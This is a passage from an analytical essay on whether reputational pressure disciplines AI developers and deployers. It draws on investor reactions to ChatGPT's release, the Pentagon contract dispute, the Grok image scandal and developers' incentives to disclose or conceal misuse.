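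Investors may also act before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied US-listed companies around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used ESG ratings, which score firms on environmental, social and governance matters, to measure how well each company managed social risks. Over about two weeks, abnormal returns averaged −2.9% for the fifth of firms with the lowest ratings and about +1% for the fifth with the highest.

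The link between ratings and returns was stronger for companies more exposed to AI and came mainly from scores for social matters such as data privacy. Options that pay out after a crash became relatively more expensive for firms with poor social ratings, but analysts didn't change their profit forecasts for these firms any differently than for firms with better ratings. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors feared rare, severe incidents. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money, so a badly run deployer's risks cost it money even if no misuse comes to light.

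Reputational pressure seems to affect only the worst firms. The bottom fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, but above the middle, better ratings made little difference. The penalty may not have lasted. Among AI-exposed firms, a portfolio that bought the lowest-rated shares and bet against the highest-rated gained about 55% over 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as compensation for holding riskier shares, though investors may instead have overreacted at first.

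Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies to study firms that adopt AI, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in those years. The share-price evidence is therefore mostly about large deployers.

Investors also need to know about an incident before they can react to it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed in their securities filings, both when the incident began and in the next filing. The filings covered system failures far more often than harms to society. The results suggest that companies add missing risks to later filings only when someone can hold them to account. The comparison doesn't include fines, lawsuits or share prices, so it can't show whether the omitted risks mattered financially to the companies.

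The AI Incident Database has a related gap because volunteers and staff build it from news coverage. Its patterns therefore describe incidents that reached the press, which are also the ones most likely to damage a company's reputation. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the database, argues that it is most useful for learning how companies, victims and lawmakers respond after a failure.

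### What business buyers care about

Businesses provide most of the revenue that a licensing developer could lose, but few surveys test whether a supplier's safety record affects what they buy. The customers Anthropic consulted about monitoring objected to the company keeping their data, which gives some indication of what businesses care about. A bank choosing a model may care more about who can read its own prompts than about what the developer's other customers do. Reputation could then push a developer towards less monitoring, because the bank sees the data retention rule in its contract but not the fraud that the logs would have revealed.

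The business customers that contacted Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute were worried about the government's measures, not about misuse. Their concern shows that businesses pay attention to a supplier's standing when it threatens their revenue, but it does not show that they would leave a developer because another deployer had misused its model.

### Consumers and the Pentagon dispute

Consumers reacted to the developers' policies within days. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on 27 February, some ChatGPT users called for a boycott, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US free app chart that weekend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon conceded that the company had rushed the deal, and OpenAI added wording about surveillance to the agreement.

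The chart measures downloads over a short period, so it doesn't show how many people stayed or paid. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $100 million a year, which about 417,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would replace. Replacing $2 billion of lost business would take about 8.3 million. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars in 2026, so new subscriptions would probably have covered the lost contract more easily than the wider losses.

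The Pentagon had demanded unrestricted lawful use, but consumers can't boycott the Pentagon, so they turned on OpenAI, which had chosen to sell to it. Their pressure changed some of the wording but didn't end the contract. Anthropic gained consumers but lost government work because it kept its limits. A developer that serves both consumers and the government can't please both with the same reputation.

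Both companies had announced their positions publicly. A consumer who switches apps over a published policy might not learn that a deployer had quietly broken one.

### Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026, users of the social network X were getting Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised versions of photographs of real people, including some who appeared to be minors. xAI owned X, so the same company had trained the model, put it in the product and set the rules. The blame fell on the company that had chosen to take the risk, and nobody had to work out whether the developer or a separate deployer was responsible.

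Governments imposed most of the consequences. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, who were easier to identify but could still use the tool. It later said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Large investors and buyers seem to have been less troubled. xAI announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion, but this is weak evidence of indifference because the investors had probably agreed their terms before the scandal broke. Hegseth announced the same month that Grok would join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which is stronger evidence because the scandal was already in the news. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February. xAI may still have lost individual customers or staff because of its reputation, but it kept its access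 to capital and to one of the world's largest buyers.

The EU's later ban on systems that create such images applies to any company that sells a system without reasonable safeguards, so firms that had kept their filters on throughout also had to show that they complied. Tirole's argument predicts that sort of outcome, since companies that took care ended up sharing the burden created by one that didn't.

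### Large developers and small deployers

In Klein and Leffler's argument, reputation disciplines a firm to the extent that its future profit depends on its name. Large developers have more to lose than small deployers, but size is only a rough proxy for that dependence. One false citation from its chatbot could ruin a small law firm that relies on local recommendations. A large developer whose customers have no good alternative might lose few of them after a serious scandal. The blame surveys also suggest that people criticize a named deployer more than the company that trained the model.

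Reputation does least to discipline a deployer that sells to strangers, uses a disposable name and expects to be gone in a year. Insurance could discipline such a deployer instead. Catalini and colleagues expect insuring the results of AI work to become a valuable business. An insurer that had to pay for harm from the deployer's app would want to check whether the app had a working filter, and would charge more if it didn't. The most careless deployers wouldn't buy cover voluntarily, so a developer would have to require it in the contract.

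### When exposure encourages silence

Misuse damages a company's reputation when people find out about it, so the company can protect its reputation by preventing either the misuse or its discovery. Suppose a developer detects a fraud by one of its deployers. If it announces the case, it loses $2 million in business. If it stays quiet and a journalist reports the fraud later, it loses $20 million, because the silence looks like a cover-up. Staying quiet has the lower expected loss if the chance of discovery is below 10%.

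Suppose a developer would lose $2 million by disclosing misuse and $20 million by being caught hiding it. If it weighs only these losses, it will keep quiet when the chance of being caught is below 10%. A developer ten times as large might lose $20 million and $200 million, which leaves the threshold at 10%. If a bigger reputation raises both losses in proportion, large developers may work harder than small ones to prevent misuse, yet be no more willing to admit it.

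Fear of reputational damage can also affect how much a developer chooses to know about the use of its models. Logs help it catch misuse, but they can later show that it had evidence of misuse and did nothing. Zero data retention removes both the evidence and this risk, though customers also have good reasons to want it.

The risk of exposure can also encourage developers to loosen their terms. If a developer forbids a use and a customer does it anyway, a newspaper can report that the developer failed to enforce its own rules. Without the rule, the newspaper can report only the customer's conduct. Google and Meta both dropped behavioural-use clauses from major open-weight releases in 2026, and neither now has to explain why nobody enforces them. Both probably wanted to attract outside developers, however, so these cases are consistent with the objection but don't prove it.

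Anthropic's published case studies of misuse, including some that no outsider had reported, are evidence on the other side. They may earn it a reputation for vigilance, particularly with governments, that outweighs the embarrassment. But a company gains most by publicising misuse that it caught and stopped, and would find it much harder to disclose fraud that it missed for a year or tolerated because the customer was valuable.

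Independent testing, such as PIRG's tests of FoloToy's bear, makes it riskier for a developer to stay silent. In the example above, if testing raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 15%, the expected cost of silence would rise from $1 million to $3 million, and the developer would do better to disclose the fraud.
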